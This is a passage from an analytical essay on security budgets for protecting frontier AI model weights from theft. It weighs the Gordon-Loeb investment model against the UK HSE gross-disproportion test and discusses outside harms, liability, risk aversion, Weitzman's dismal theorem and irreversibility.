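The exception is measures that work only in combination, such as blocks on all three of a state's routes to the weights. The company should test these together. Suppose the three blocks cost $3 billion in total and cut the chance of theft from 20% to 5%, averting $15 billion in expected losses. The company still shouldn't bundle in an unrelated fourth measure that costs $4 billion and cuts the chance from 5% to 4%, averting $1 billion. All four together would cost $7 billion and avert $16 billion, which passes at a factor of 1. Tested separately, with the three blocks already in place, the fourth costs four times what it averts, so it fails at a factor of 1 or 3 and passes at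 10.

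## First dispute: whose losses count

In the example theft, a company that follows the original Gordon-Loeb model budgets as if the loss were $10 billion, while one that follows HSE's method with a disproportion factor of 10 budgets as if it were $910 billion. HSE's bias toward safety explains only part of that gap, because including harm to outsiders would raise the loss to $100 billion even with no factor applied.

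### What each rule counts

In Gordon and Loeb's model, λ is the firm's loss from a breach. For an AI company this would mostly mean lost customers, a damaged reputation and a smaller lead over rivals. HSE counts the harm avoided to workers, the public and the wider community as the benefit of preventing an accident. This harm covers deaths, injuries, ill health and, where relevant, environmental damage, and it can include the cost of evacuation and cleanup. HSE subtracts any money the company itself saves from the cost of the measure. It doesn't require a company to consider its reputation, share price or market share, though it notes that these often influence the decision.

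So most of what a firm would put into λ is missing from HSE's benefits, and vice versa.

Neither list was made for stolen model weights. HSE's categories would cover the deaths if a thief used a model to build a pathogen. They would help much less if a foreign government used the model to catch up militarily or commercially, since that harm need not involve casualties or pollution. A regulator would first have to decide whether lost national advantage counts.

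HSE's accounting is also lopsided because it counts harm to other people but only the duty holder's own costs. If tighter security delayed a model that would have helped hospitals, the company could count its lost income, but the patients' loss would not count. This tilts the test toward safety even before any disproportion factor is applied. Someone who wants to count everyone's losses should include losses like the patients' too.

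The disproportion factor multiplies benefits but not savings, so how a company classifies an avoided loss also matters. Avoided repair costs are normally a saving, but HSE says a company may have to treat them as a benefit if the damaged plant is itself there for safety, such as one that treats hazardous waste. At a factor of 10, each dollar of those costs would then count ten times as much.

### Adding outside harm to the Gordon-Loeb model

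Gordon and Loeb returned to the harm they had left out in a project for the US Department of Homeland Security. Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector*, asked how counting it changes the most that a firm should spend. Their extension splits the loss into a private part, *L*_P, and an external part, *L*_E. The same breach causes both, so the breach function stays as it was. The budget that is best for everyone satisfies

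−*S*_z × (*L*_P + *L*_E) = 1,

and for the same breach functions as before, the ceiling becomes

*z* ≤ (1/e) × *v* × (*L*_P + *L*_E).

They conclude that counting outside harm raises the best budget by at most 37% of the expected outside harm.

The ceiling rises by 37% of the expected outside harm, but the budget can rise by more. The firm in the original worked case had $400,000 at stake, a 50% vulnerability and a best budget of $41,421. If half of the $400,000 falls on outsiders and the firm counts only its own $200,000, it should spend nothing, because its first dollar saves exactly one dollar. Counting all the losses raises the budget to $41,421, which is 41% of the $100,000 expected outside harm but still well below the total ceiling of $73,576. The increase can pass 37% because the firm's private budget started far below its own ceiling.

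The difference is small for a firm whose breaches mostly hurt itself. But if outside harm is *m* times the firm's loss, the ceiling is (1 + *m*)/e of the firm's own expected loss, which exceeds 100% once *m* is above about 1.7. The next table varies only the outside harm in the example theft. It uses the first breach function from the earlier calculations and fixes the company's loss at $10 billion, so its own expected loss is $2 billion.

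| Outside harm, as a multiple of the company's loss | Best budget for everyone | Share of the company's own expected loss | Ceiling, as the same share | Net benefit lost if the company ignores outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.50 billion | 25% | 37% | $0 |
| 1 | $0.91 billion | 46% | 74% | $0.2 billion |
| 4 | $1.74 billion | 87% | 184% | $1.5 billion |
| 9 | $2.66 billion | 133% | 368% | $4.7 billion |
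| 99 | $9.50 billion | 475% | 3,679% | $81 billion |

The best budget exceeds the company's own expected loss once outside harm is a little over five times the company's. Beyond that point, the advice to spend well below the expected loss still holds if that loss includes everyone's, but the company would be spending more than it could possibly save for itself. The total loss in the bottom row is 100 times that in the top row, but the budget is only 19 times larger, so ignoring outsiders is most wasteful when their losses are greatest.

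### Why the company doesn't face the full loss

If victims could recover all their losses from the company, outside harm would become private harm and the net-benefit rule would work without a regulator. American law partly supports such recovery. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that a developer that fails to take reasonable care of its weights can be liable in negligence when a thief uses them to kill people. He cites a 2008 Florida decision that whoever holds anthrax has a duty to guard against its theft and criminal misuse. Products liability, some forms of which don't require proof of carelessness, wouldn't apply because the company never sold or distributed the stolen model.

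But a company can't pay out more than it has. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets and a possible catastrophe costing $200 billion. A $10 million safety programme cuts the chance of catastrophe from 2% to 1%, a $50 million programme cuts it to 0.5%, and a $200 million programme cuts it to 0.1%. The $200 million programme is best for society, since it averts $800 million more expected harm than the $50 million one. But to the developer, each percentage point of risk removed is worth only $50 million. If it is liable however careful it was, it stops at the cheapest programme, because spending the next $40 million would save it only $25 million.

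Ramakrishnan thinks a negligence rule does better, since a developer that bought more safety might persuade a jury that it had been careful and owe nothing. In his example, if the $50 million programme were certain to clear the developer, buying it would leave the developer $10 million better off than buying the cheapest one. But neither liability rule would lead a risk-neutral developer to buy the $200 million programme, because it costs twice what the developer expects to lose with no safety programme at all.

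The cap matters only when the harm exceeds the company's value. A company as valuable as OpenAI might be able to pay for $90 billion of outside harm, though its value depends on future profits that the theft could destroy. It could not pay for the $990 billion in the table's bottom row.

Victims would also have to show whose model hurt them. Ramakrishnan points out that this is hard when the attacker used an open-weight model, because the developer has no log of its use. It is hard for a stolen copy for the same reason. The victims would then have to show that better security would have prevented the theft, and a company robbed by an intelligence service could reply that no reasonable measure would have stopped it. Courts sometimes relax the requirement to prove causation when a defendant was clearly careless. If outsiders recovered 10% of their losses on average, the example company would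 count $19 billion in losses and spend about $0.9 billion, a third of what would be best for everyone.

Insurance could help if insurers demanded better security in return for cover. However, *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), from the White House Council of Economic Advisers, found that the market is held back because firms share vulnerabilities, so many can be hit at once, and because data on past attacks is scarce. According to an essay in Noema, damages for an AI system that killed a million people would bankrupt its maker and exceed any plausible policy. State attacks may not be covered at all, since in 2022 Lloyd's of London told insurers in its market to exclude at least the most disruptive state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies.

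Liability can also backfire. Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks, because what they find becomes evidence against them. A company that suspected a theft would have a similar reason not to investigate it thoroughly.

### Proposals to change who pays

Proposals in 2026 conflicted. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, wrote the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) as a model bill for state legislatures. It would make developers pay for catastrophic harm caused by a frontier model, however careful they had been. Catastrophic harm includes 100 deaths or more than $1 billion of property damage within a year.

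The bill doesn't mention theft. Its main clause covers all catastrophic harm that a frontier model causes, which could include harm from a stolen copy. But the bill declares developing, training and releasing a model to be the abnormally dangerous activity, and its clause on weights applies to a developer that releases them. A company whose model was stolen could argue that it had released nothing. Even if a court disagreed, the liability would be strict, so the problem of limited assets would apply in full.

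Illinois lawmakers considered the opposite in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026). As introduced in February, it would protect a developer from liability for critical harms unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly, provided it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*, the bill defines critical harm as at least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in property damage. A company that was careless with its weights would then apparently owe nothing for the worst outcomes, while ordinary negligence law still covered smaller ones. Its budget would fall back toward the $0.5 billion based on its own loss alone.

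*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from July, lists the exfiltration of a frontier model's weights as a "critical safety incident", alongside loss of control of the model. This definition treats theft as a safety problem but doesn't by itself make anyone pay for the harm.

Governments could also share the cost. The example company would need about $1.5 billion to be no worse off after raising its spending from $0.5 billion to the $2.66 billion that is best for everyone, and the increase would cut expected harm to outsiders by about $6 billion. Executives surveyed by Gordon and colleagues said that cost sharing, grants and tax incentives would do most to make them spend more on security. They would benefit from those measures, and the executives the researchers interviewed strongly resisted more federal regulation. Still, who should pay for protection is a separate question from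 how much society should buy.

### How strong is the evidence of underinvestment?

Economic theory predicts that firms will spend too little when others bear part of the loss. The most direct evidence of this reasoning comes from interviews by Gordon and colleagues, in which senior executives gave little, if any, consideration to harm outside the firm when making cybersecurity decisions. They mostly thought of risk as expected loss. But the interviews took place before frontier AI companies had models like today's to protect, and we can't work out from them how much more the executives should have spent.

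The researchers also studied four companies that had suffered major breaches: Target, Neiman Marcus, RSA and JPMorgan Chase. Such companies raised their security spending substantially right after a breach, although the long-term financial damage was usually not significant. The limited damage fits the idea that a firm bears only part of the loss. The jump in spending is harder to interpret, but it may mean that the companies had underestimated their own risk, which would be a mistake even under a rule that ignores losses to outsiders.

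According to the Council of Economic Advisers, Home Depot lost about $300 million after hackers stole 56 million payment card details from it in 2014, and a credit union association put the cost to card issuers at $440 million. The two figures may overlap, because Home Depot later settled with some credit unions, and the association represented firms that wanted compensation. If the figures are accepted as they stand, outside harm was about 1.5 times the retailer's own loss, and the Gordon-Loeb ceiling would be 92% of the retailer's expected loss. In the example theft, outside harm is 9 times the firm's own loss.

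When the credit-reporting company Equifax announced a huge breach in 2017, shares in its rivals TransUnion and Experian fell by over 18% relative to the market within seven trading days. The Council attributes the fall partly to consumers freezing their credit at all three companies and partly to fear of new regulation. Losses caused by fear of regulation aren't really harm from the breach.

Another of its cases suggests that a firm that depends on its know-how may instead bear a very large loss itself. In 2014 American prosecutors charged Chinese hackers with stealing business secrets from several organisations, including the US subsidiary of SolarWorld, a German solar company. SolarWorld lost 35% of its market value in the following days, though the drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it filed for insolvency in 2017. An AI company whose main asset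 is its lead might be similar, which would raise its private budget and leave less underinvestment to correct.

Looking at a single theft may also understate the harm to outsiders. Pym, Swierzbinski and Williams, in *The Need For Public Policy Interventions in Information Security*, model attackers who choose whether to attack at all. When one target spends more on defence, attacks become less profitable, and every other target benefits. No firm counts that benefit, so Pym and colleagues see a role for a regulator that sets minimum spending. Their example is the Conficker worm, which mostly used infected machines to attack others. Many companies were slow to remove it because removal cost them more than it saved, and 1.7 million machines were still infected nearly four years later.

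However, their attackers pick targets at random, while a state that wants a frontier model can choose the company that protects it worst. Stronger protection at one company may then push the theft onto a rival with a model nearly as good, in which case outsiders gain much less than the company's own figures suggest. This weakens the case for asking one company to spend billions alone but strengthens the case for a minimum for all of them.

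There is good reason to think that companies leave outside harm out of their budgets, and fair evidence that this harm can exceed their own loss. But a regulator can't work out from this how much an AI company underspends on protecting its weights, because that would depend on a breach function nobody knows.

### Does counting everyone's losses make the factor unnecessary?

If the decision-maker is risk-neutral and has an unbiased estimate of the loss, then once the company counts the full $100 billion, a factor of 1 gives the right budget by definition, and anything higher wastes money. HSE already counts every death among the public at full value before multiplying, so the gross disproportion test can't be defended on the grounds that its factor corrects for companies' neglect of the public.

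The argument is weaker when the sum leaves out some losses. A regulator may have a fairly good idea of what a theft would cost the company but no credible figure for the harm a stolen model would do to outsiders. It could then multiply the company's loss by 10 and hope that this roughly covers everyone else's losses.

This worked in the earlier budgets only because total harm was exactly ten times the company's loss. If outside harm were equal to the company's loss, the same factor would produce a net benefit of $0.7 billion, less than the $1.5 billion from leaving the company alone. If outside harm were 99 times the company's loss, the factor would be far too low, but it would still raise the net benefit from about $100 billion to $166 billion, out of a possible $181 billion. A crude factor is therefore reasonable if the regulator is confident that outside harm is very large. But a regulator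 with that confidence already has a rough estimate of outside harm, and might as well publish it.

Private loss is also the wrong quantity to multiply, because it can be small when the public's loss is large. A smaller developer could have an equally dangerous model, so that a theft would still cost outsiders $90 billion but cost the developer only $1 billion. With a factor of 10, the developer would spend $0.5 billion, when the best budget for everyone is about $2.5 billion. The same problem arises if a company expects a theft to stay secret, because secrecy reduces its own loss but not the danger to the public.

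A direct estimate of the outside harm can do better without being very precise. With the example's breach function, a regulator that estimated the total loss at three times its true value, or at a third of it, would give up about $1 billion of the possible $14.2 billion net benefit. With an estimate ten times too high, it would give up about $4.7 billion.

If a regulator adopts a disproportion factor of 10 to stand in for harm to outsiders, and later starts counting that harm directly, it has to drop the factor or justify it on other grounds. Otherwise it counts the same harm twice.

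## Second dispute: does catastrophe justify paying more than expected value?

According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a company that runs AI agents, which are programs that act with little supervision, should spend no more on controls than a third of the harm it expects the agents to cause. The paper calls spending more than that "over-insuring". But people routinely over-insure in this sense. Insurers have to charge more than they expect to pay out, and customers accept this because they would rather pay slightly more than their expected loss every year than risk losing their house.

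Once everyone's losses count, the best budget for the example theft is $2.66 billion if the decision-maker is risk-neutral. That figure already includes harm to outsiders, so spending more needs another reason. A large budget alone doesn't show that someone is paying more than the risk-neutral amount. Ebel and Mitra, in whose model the attacker gives up when protection is strong enough, find that even a risk-neutral firm may do best by spending up to the whole potential loss. The arguments below are for spending more than the risk-neutral budget, which means a disproportion factor above 1.

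### Risk aversion

Economists describe attitudes to risk with a utility function, *u*, which measures how much good a given amount of wealth does its owner. For a risk-averse person, each extra dollar does less good than the one before, so a loss twice as large is more than twice as bad. *A Local Mean Field Analysis of Security Investments in Networks* (2008) uses this idea to model risk-averse agents who decide whether to pay for security. The most that someone with wealth *w* would pay to escape a loss ℓ with probability *p* is the amount *m* that satisfies

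*p* × *u*(*w* − ℓ) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(*w*) = *u*(*w* − *m*).

Dividing *m* by the expected loss, *p* × ℓ, gives the number of dollars this person would pay to avert one dollar of expected loss. That number is an implied disproportion factor. When *p* is small, it depends only on the utility function and on *f*, the share of wealth at stake. For logarithmic utility it is

−ln(1 − *f*) / *f*,

and for a relative risk aversion of 2 it is

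1 / (1 − *f*).

Relative risk aversion measures how quickly an extra dollar gains value as a person gets poorer. At a value of 2, halving someone's wealth makes an extra dollar worth four times as much to them. Logarithmic utility has a relative risk aversion of 1. Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, gives 1.5 to 4 as the range in macroeconomics and finance. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, considers 2 plausible.

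| Share of wealth lost | Risk aversion 1 | Risk aversion 1.5 | Risk aversion 2 | Risk aversion 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.11 | 1.24 |
| 50% | 1.39 | 1.66 | 2.00 | 4.67 |
| 90% | 2.56 | 4.81 | 10.0 | 370 |

At a risk aversion of 2, a factor of 10 therefore requires a loss of 90% of everything, and even at 4 it requires a loss of about 63%. The $100 billion lost in the example theft is less than 0.1% of the world's yearly output of over $100 trillion, so risk aversion adds almost nothing. A theft that cost $10 trillion would justify a factor of only about 1.1 at a risk aversion of 2.

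This calculation spreads the loss evenly over everyone, but real harm is uneven. If the $90 billion of outside harm fell on a million people who each lost half of their wealth, the factor for those people would be 2 at the same risk aversion. A government could offset some of this concentrated harm by compensating victims afterwards, which would probably be cheaper than counting every loss double in advance, though it couldn't compensate people who died.

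The formulas also fail when the chance of loss is high. Suppose a society with a risk aversion of 2 faces a 20% chance of losing 90% of its wealth. Its expected loss is 18% of its wealth, and it would pay at most 64% to remove the risk, or 3.6 times the expected loss. It couldn't pay ten times the expected loss, because that would be 180% of its wealth.

Gordon and Loeb expected a risk-averse firm to spend more than their model recommends. Economists have since studied such firms directly, as Huang, Hu and Behara did in *An economic analysis of the optimal information security investment* (2008). However, risk aversion doesn't always raise the budget. Suppose a developer worth $11 billion has a risk aversion of 2 and would lose $10 billion in a theft. It should pay up to $5 to avert a dollar of expected loss if the chance of theft is 1%, but only 44 cents if the chance is 20%, less than the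 dollar a risk-neutral firm would pay. This is because money spent on protection is gone even if the theft succeeds, which is when the developer would need it most.

So risk aversion is a weak argument for a high factor unless the theft could ruin most of society. In that case, the factor in the table depends heavily on how close the loss is to total. At a risk aversion of 2, it is 10 for a 90% loss, 100 for a 99% loss and 1,000 for a 99.9% loss.

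### Doubt about the probability

The utility calculation assumes known probabilities, but nobody knows the probability of a weight theft. RAND's scores for different methods of attack don't measure the probability that a state will steal a particular developer's weights.

Suppose a company's best guess is a 2% chance of theft, but it thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 0.2% or 20%. The average of those is 10.1%, which is 5.05 times the guess. As with the accident rate at the chemical plant, multiplying the guess by 5 only restores the expected value, and multiplying the average by 5 counts the uncertainty twice.

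The same thing happens when experts disagree, as RAND's experts did about defences against states. If half of a panel put the chance of theft at 1% and half put it at 90%, the average is 45.5%. A company that settled on 10% as a compromise would be using less than a quarter of that average.

This argument has a limit, because a probability can't exceed 100%. In the example theft the starting chance is 20%, so the average chance can be at most five times that, and doubt about the chance alone can't justify a factor of 10. Doubt about the size of the loss has no such limit. If the best guess is $100 billion but the loss is equally likely to be $10 billion or $1 trillion, the average loss is $505 billion. With the breach function *v* / (α*z* + 1), this raises the best budget from $2.66 billion to $6.6 billion. Applying a factor of 10 as well would raise it to $22 billion.

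A better objection is that uncertainty about an attacker doesn't always make protection more valuable, because a measure's value depends on how much it lowers the chance of theft. Suppose a company estimates a 2% chance of theft and expects a measure to halve it. If the true chance is equally likely to be 0.2% or 20%, and the measure halves it either way, the measure averts 5.05 times as much harm on average as the company estimated. But the chance might be 20% because the attacker is good enough to get around the measure. Then the measure averts nothing in the bad case and lowers the chance by 0.1 percentage points in the good case, so on average it averts a twentieth of the harm the company estimated.

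HSE handles uncertainty by asking companies to redo their calculations with different inputs, especially when a company uses the calculation to reject a measure. A company can avoid HSE's extra margin for errors in the inputs by showing that its inputs were already conservative or that its range of uncertainty is appropriate.

For the chemical plant, that margin raised the cost at which a measure could be refused from 10 times its apparent benefit to 30 times. For weight theft, the inputs could easily be wrong by a factor of 10, so the same reasoning would raise the threshold to 100 times. In the example, that means spending $31 billion to avert $19.7 billion of expected loss. HSE's approach also corrects only for estimates that are too low, whereas averaging over the possible values corrects in both directions and counts the uncertainty only once.

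### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Expected loss can guide spending only if it is finite. Weitzman argued in 2009 that for some catastrophes it isn't, because as outcomes get worse, their probability falls too slowly to offset the greater harm.

His example was climate change. He asked how much consumption people today would give up so that society had one more unit of consumption in a future that might be disastrous. If today's consumption is 1 and future consumption is *C*, that amount is the average value of

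β × *C*^(−η),

where η is relative risk aversion and β is a discount for the future. At a risk aversion of 2, an extra unit is worth 10,000 times more to a society that has lost 99% of its consumption than to one that has lost nothing.

He then supposed that the logarithm of *C* follows a bell curve. If people know how wide the curve is, the probability of a disaster falls faster with its severity than the value of the extra unit rises, so the average is finite. But people have to estimate the width from limited evidence. Averaging over every width that fits the evidence gives a curve that looks almost the same in the middle but has a "fat tail", meaning that the chance of an extreme outcome falls slowly as the outcome gets worse. The value of the extra unit now rises faster than the probability falls, so the average is infinite. It remains infinite with any finite amount of evidence.

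Nobody would pay an infinite amount, so Weitzman set a floor under consumption. He based it on what a society would pay to lower the chance of its own collapse, just as economists infer the value of a life from what people pay to avoid small risks of death. A value of 100 times yearly consumption per person, which is about what studies give for one life, put the floor at 1% of today's consumption, and a value of 1,000 times put it at 0.1%. The dismal theorem is that the average grows without limit as this value rises. Nobody knows the value of a civilisation to within a factor of ten, so a cost-benefit analysis that depends on it can't give a reliable answer.

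One objection is that tiny probabilities of vast harm would then dominate every decision. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, imagines an asteroid that society could deflect for $10 trillion. With Weitzman's kind of utility function and no floor, society should pay even if the chance of impact were 1 in 10^20. Nordhaus thinks people accept a tiny chance of ruin when preventing it is extremely expensive, and concludes that the utility function must be wrong near zero consumption.

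Pindyck makes a similar criticism. He compared two distributions of future warming, both with about a 10% chance of at least 4.5°C. The fat-tailed one gave a 4.1% chance of 10°C or more, and the thin-tailed one gave 0.7%. Without a limit on how valuable an extra unit of consumption can become, the fat-tailed distribution implied that society should give up nearly all its output to reduce warming. With a limit, it no longer did. If the value reached its limit before warming got close to 10°C, the thin-tailed distribution justified more spending than the fat-tailed one.

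Nordhaus also tested whether real disasters have tails fat enough for the theorem. He looked at falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. In 11% of cases output fell by at least 15%, and in about 1% it fell by more than half. The theorem requires risk aversion to exceed 1 plus a number that measures how thin the tail is. He took 3 as a representative value, so risk aversion would have to be at least 4, which he considers higher than people normally show.

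This evidence is weaker than it looks. For falls of more than 70%, his estimate was 2.36, which lowers the threshold to about 3.4, within Pindyck's range. That estimate is rough and depends partly on one country, Liberia. All these countries could also trade with others that weren't in trouble, which wouldn't be true in a global catastrophe. Published tests of the theorem are mixed too. *Testing the dismal theorem* examined estimates of the damage from carbon emissions. Two of three climate-economy models didn't support the theorem, the third did at low discount rates, and a pool of earlier estimates gave it qualified support.

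Replying to his critics in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011), Weitzman calls infinity "a side show". Critics can remove it by limiting utility or cutting off the tail, but then the answer depends on where they put the limit, and they have no good way to choose. He adds that a policymaker who gives equal credence to a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed model should lean toward the fat-tailed one, because ignoring a real catastrophe costs far more than preparing for an imaginary one. This is an ordinary expected value argument, since averaging the two models already gives the catastrophic one more influence without any disproportion factor.

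Whether the theorem applies to stolen weights depends on what the theft could lead to. Weitzman limits the theorem to risks that threaten everything at once, and says that most risks touch only a small part of what people have. A theft that helped a foreign company catch up would be a limited risk, but one that led to an engineered pandemic might not be. Weitzman listed pandemics, biotechnology and "runaway computer systems" among possible rivals to climate change, though he thought climate change more worrying and admitted that this was perhaps only intuition.

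Nordhaus also objects that the theorem describes how bad the future might be without including any policy. If nothing can prevent the worst asteroid, its size shouldn't affect how much people spend on asteroid defence. Similarly, if equivalent weights will be free to download within months, most of the catastrophic risk will remain however well one company guards its own copy. Only the part of the tail that protection removes should affect the security budget.

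### The loss estimate matters more than the factor

The choice of how extreme a loss to plan for can change the budget more than any disproportion factor British regulators use. The table below keeps the 20% chance of theft and the breach function *v* / (α*z* + 1) fixed, and changes only the total loss and the factor.

| Total loss from a theft | Budget, *k* = 1 | Budget, *k* = 3 | Budget, *k* = 10 |
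|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $2.7 billion | $5.0 billion | $9.5 billion |
| $1 trillion | $9.5 billion | $16.8 billion | $31 billion |
| $10 trillion | $31 billion | $54 billion | $99.5 billion |
| $100 trillion | $99.5 billion | $173 billion | $316 billion |

Raising the factor from 1 to 10 has the same effect as raising the loss tenfold. But the factors people argue for usually fall between 1 and 10, while their estimates of the loss can differ 1,000-fold. Someone who expects commercial damage would start in the top row, and someone who expects a global pandemic might start in the bottom row.

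Weitzman's rough value for preventing one death in the United States is $10 million. At that value, the $90 billion of outside harm in the example equals 9,000 deaths. If there is also a 1% chance that a thief would use the model to cause 10 million deaths, valued at $100 trillion, the expected cost of a theft rises by $1 trillion. The best budget then becomes about $10 billion, slightly more than a factor of 10 would have produced. A company that leaves this possibility out and applies a factor of 10 would therefore set nearly the same budget as one that includes it and applies no factor.

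But the calculation has no obvious place to stop. At the same rate, the lives of the 8 billion people now alive would be worth $80 quadrillion. A one-in-a-million chance that a theft killed everyone would therefore add $80 billion, nearly as much as all the other outside harm. Nobody can tell a one-in-a-million chance from a one-in-a-billion chance of something that has never happened.

Nordhaus suggests a way to check how serious this problem is. He describes planners who must decide how far from a fault line people may build. They start with earthquakes that happen at least once a century, then add rarer and rarer ones. If the required distance soon stops changing, the rare events don't matter much. If it keeps growing, from 100 metres to 200, 400 and 1,000, the answer depends on events the planners know nothing about. A company could do the same with the consequences of a theft, and publish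 the point where it stopped.

One reason to stop is that a person's willingness to pay can't exceed their income. The $10 million figure comes from small risks, and multiplying it by everyone alive gives far more money than exists. Weitzman more modestly treats a 1 in 20 chance of "the death of humanity" as worth ten years of income per person, and he warns that this figure has serious flaws.

Another reason, from Pindyck, is that climate change, nuclear terrorism and pandemics all compete for the same money. If society would pay 10% of its output to avoid each of 12 such catastrophes considered alone, avoiding all 12 would take 120% of its output. So when there are more than a few, it should spend less on each than it would if that were the only one. This is a version of the objection that money spent on one risk could save more lives elsewhere, and it applies even to someone who takes extreme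 losses very seriously.

### A theft can't be undone

Weitzman explains why irreversibility matters by comparing two pollutants. Sulphur dioxide clears quickly, so people can wait to see how bad it is and then cut emissions. Waiting is much more dangerous with carbon dioxide, because even if all emissions stopped, about 70% of the increase above the pre-industrial level would remain after a century and about 40% after a thousand years.

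A company can't recall stolen model weights, just as it can't recall carbon dioxide it has emitted. It may not learn how dangerous a model is until months after training it, and by then someone may have stolen a copy.

Pindyck points out that money spent on prevention is often irreversible too. A society that insulates its homes can't get the money back if warming turns out to be mild. The two kinds of irreversibility pull in opposite directions. Here is how they might work for an AI company:

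- The chance of theft is 10% in each of two years unless the company buys protection, which stops theft completely.
- After the first year, the company learns whether the model is dangerous. There is a 50% chance that a theft would do $200 billion of harm and a 50% chance that it would do none.
- The company can buy protection now, or wait a year and buy it only if the model turns out to be dangerous.

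Buying now averts an expected loss of $19 billion, so on the simple net-benefit rule the company should buy if protection costs less than that. Waiting exposes the company to $10 billion of expected harm in the first year but gives it a 55% chance of never having to buy protection. Buying now is therefore better than waiting only if protection costs less than about $18.2 billion.

In this case, the margin is slightly below expected value. The $19 billion already includes the harm from a theft that nobody can undo, so irreversibility needs no extra factor. The simple rule omits the value of keeping the money until the company knows more. If the company could recall stolen weights when it discovered the danger, the case for buying early would disappear.

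Construction time, by contrast, is a good reason to start early on the parts that take longest, even at some risk of waste. The SL5 standard warns that a company that waits may have no way to catch up. But this doesn't justify paying several times the expected harm for measures that the company could install in a week.

Stolen weights also give less of an advantage as rivals catch up, whereas much of the carbon dioxide now in the air will still be there in a thousand years. But if someone used the weights to start a pandemic in the months after the theft, the harm would be as irreversible as any that climate policy aims to prevent.

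### People who never agreed to the risk

Another argument for paying more than expected value depends on who benefits from the risk. A company's shareholders profit from a frontier model, while a theft could kill people who have never used it and had no say in its security. Expected value counts a dollar lost by those people the same as a dollar saved by the shareholders. Someone may reasonably think that a company should pay more than a dollar to avoid imposing a dollar of harm on a stranger.

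This view implies a disproportion factor that applies only to outside harm, as HSE's does. If a dollar of outside harm counts double, the budget for the example theft rises from $2.66 billion to $3.9 billion. If it counts tenfold, the budget is the $9.0 billion calculated earlier.

HSE's own factors don't follow this principle closely. If they were based on consent, the public should get a higher factor than workers at every level of risk. But at Sizewell B, HSE gave the public a higher factor only when the risk was high, which suggests HSE cares more about the size of a risk than about who agreed to it.

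Critics can also argue that outsiders do gain. Many people who will never own shares in an AI company may get better medicine or cheaper services from its models. They may also bear part of the burden of protection, if it makes those services more expensive or delays them. This objection is strongest for ordinary users in rich countries and weakest for people who have little access to the technology but would still be exposed to a pandemic.

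A deeper difficulty is that fairness may require a limit on each person's risk instead of a multiplier on the total. Rules such as the legal radiation limit protect each individual regardless of how many others are exposed. If the $90 billion of outside harm were 9,000 deaths spread at random over the world's population, a 20% chance of theft would give each person about a 1 in 4.4 million chance of dying. HSE considers one in a million a year broadly acceptable, so the example theft would be of little concern if judged by individual risk alone, although several developers with similar models would each add to the total.

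Inspectors also look at the severity of a major accident, so the case for a high disproportion factor depends on whether 9,000 deaths at once are worse than 9,000 separate deaths. For the victims and their families, they aren't obviously worse. A society that lost so many people at once might also lose hospitals, public order or trust in its government, but the company should include those further losses in its estimate of harm. If the public is still more upset by one large disaster after that, a regulator has to decide whether that feeling justifies spending money that could otherwise save more lives.

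The disagreement matters less for the very worst outcomes. If there were a 1 in 10,000 chance that a theft killed everyone, each person's risk in the example would be 1 in 50,000. If the model is worth stealing for a year, that is 20 times the level HSE calls broadly acceptable. Even someone who rejects any special aversion to large disasters would then need more protection to meet a limit on individual risk. But the 1 in 10,000 is as hard to estimate as any other tail probability.

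## What strong protection buys against a state attacker, and what it costs

The budgets calculated so far for the example theft assume that the first dollars of protection do the most good. But for a company defending itself against an intelligence service, spending may achieve little until the defence is almost complete. The best budget then depends mostly on what a complete defence costs.

### Breach functions that break the ceiling

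Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, looked for cases in which a firm should spend more than 37% of its expected loss. Gordon and Loeb had assumed that no sum of money makes an asset completely safe. Willemson pointed out that firms can remove some threats altogether, and tried a function that reaches zero:

*S* = *v* × (1 − *z*/*b*)^*n* for spending below *b*, and zero above it,

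where *b* is the price of complete protection and *n* controls how fast returns diminish. When *n* is large, the early dollars do most of the work. As *n* approaches 1 the curve becomes a straight line, so each dollar removes almost as much risk as the last and the firm has little reason to stop halfway.

For a given *n*, a firm should never spend more than ((*n* − 1)/*n*)^(*n* − 1) of the expected loss. The table applies this limit to the example theft, which has an expected loss of $20 billion, and sets *b* at the price where the firm should spend the most.

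| *n* | Price of complete protection | Best budget | Share of expected loss | Chance of theft left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $77.5 billion | $7.7 billion | 39% | 7.0% |
| 2 | $20 billion | $10 billion | 50% | 5.0% |
| 1.1 | $17.3 billion | $15.7 billion | 79% | 1.4% |
| 1.01 | $19.3 billion | $19.1 billion | 95% | 0.2% |

The best budget can be just under 50% even under Gordon and Loeb's own assumptions. Willemson could replace the end of the curve with one that never quite reaches zero, without moving the best budget. To get close to 100%, he had to drop the requirement that the second derivative be continuous, which he argued Gordon and Loeb's reasoning never needed. These results don't contradict the proof of the ceiling, which covers only log-convex functions.

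Willemson credits Kjell Hausken with the first counterexamples, which replaced diminishing returns with other patterns. If every dollar removes the same amount of risk, or later dollars remove more than earlier ones, the company should buy either complete protection or none. In the example theft, it should buy complete protection if that costs $19 billion and none if it costs $21 billion. If the first dollars remove little risk, later ones remove more, and the benefit finally levels off, the best budget is zero for a fairly safe asset and jumps to a large sum once vulnerability passes some threshold.

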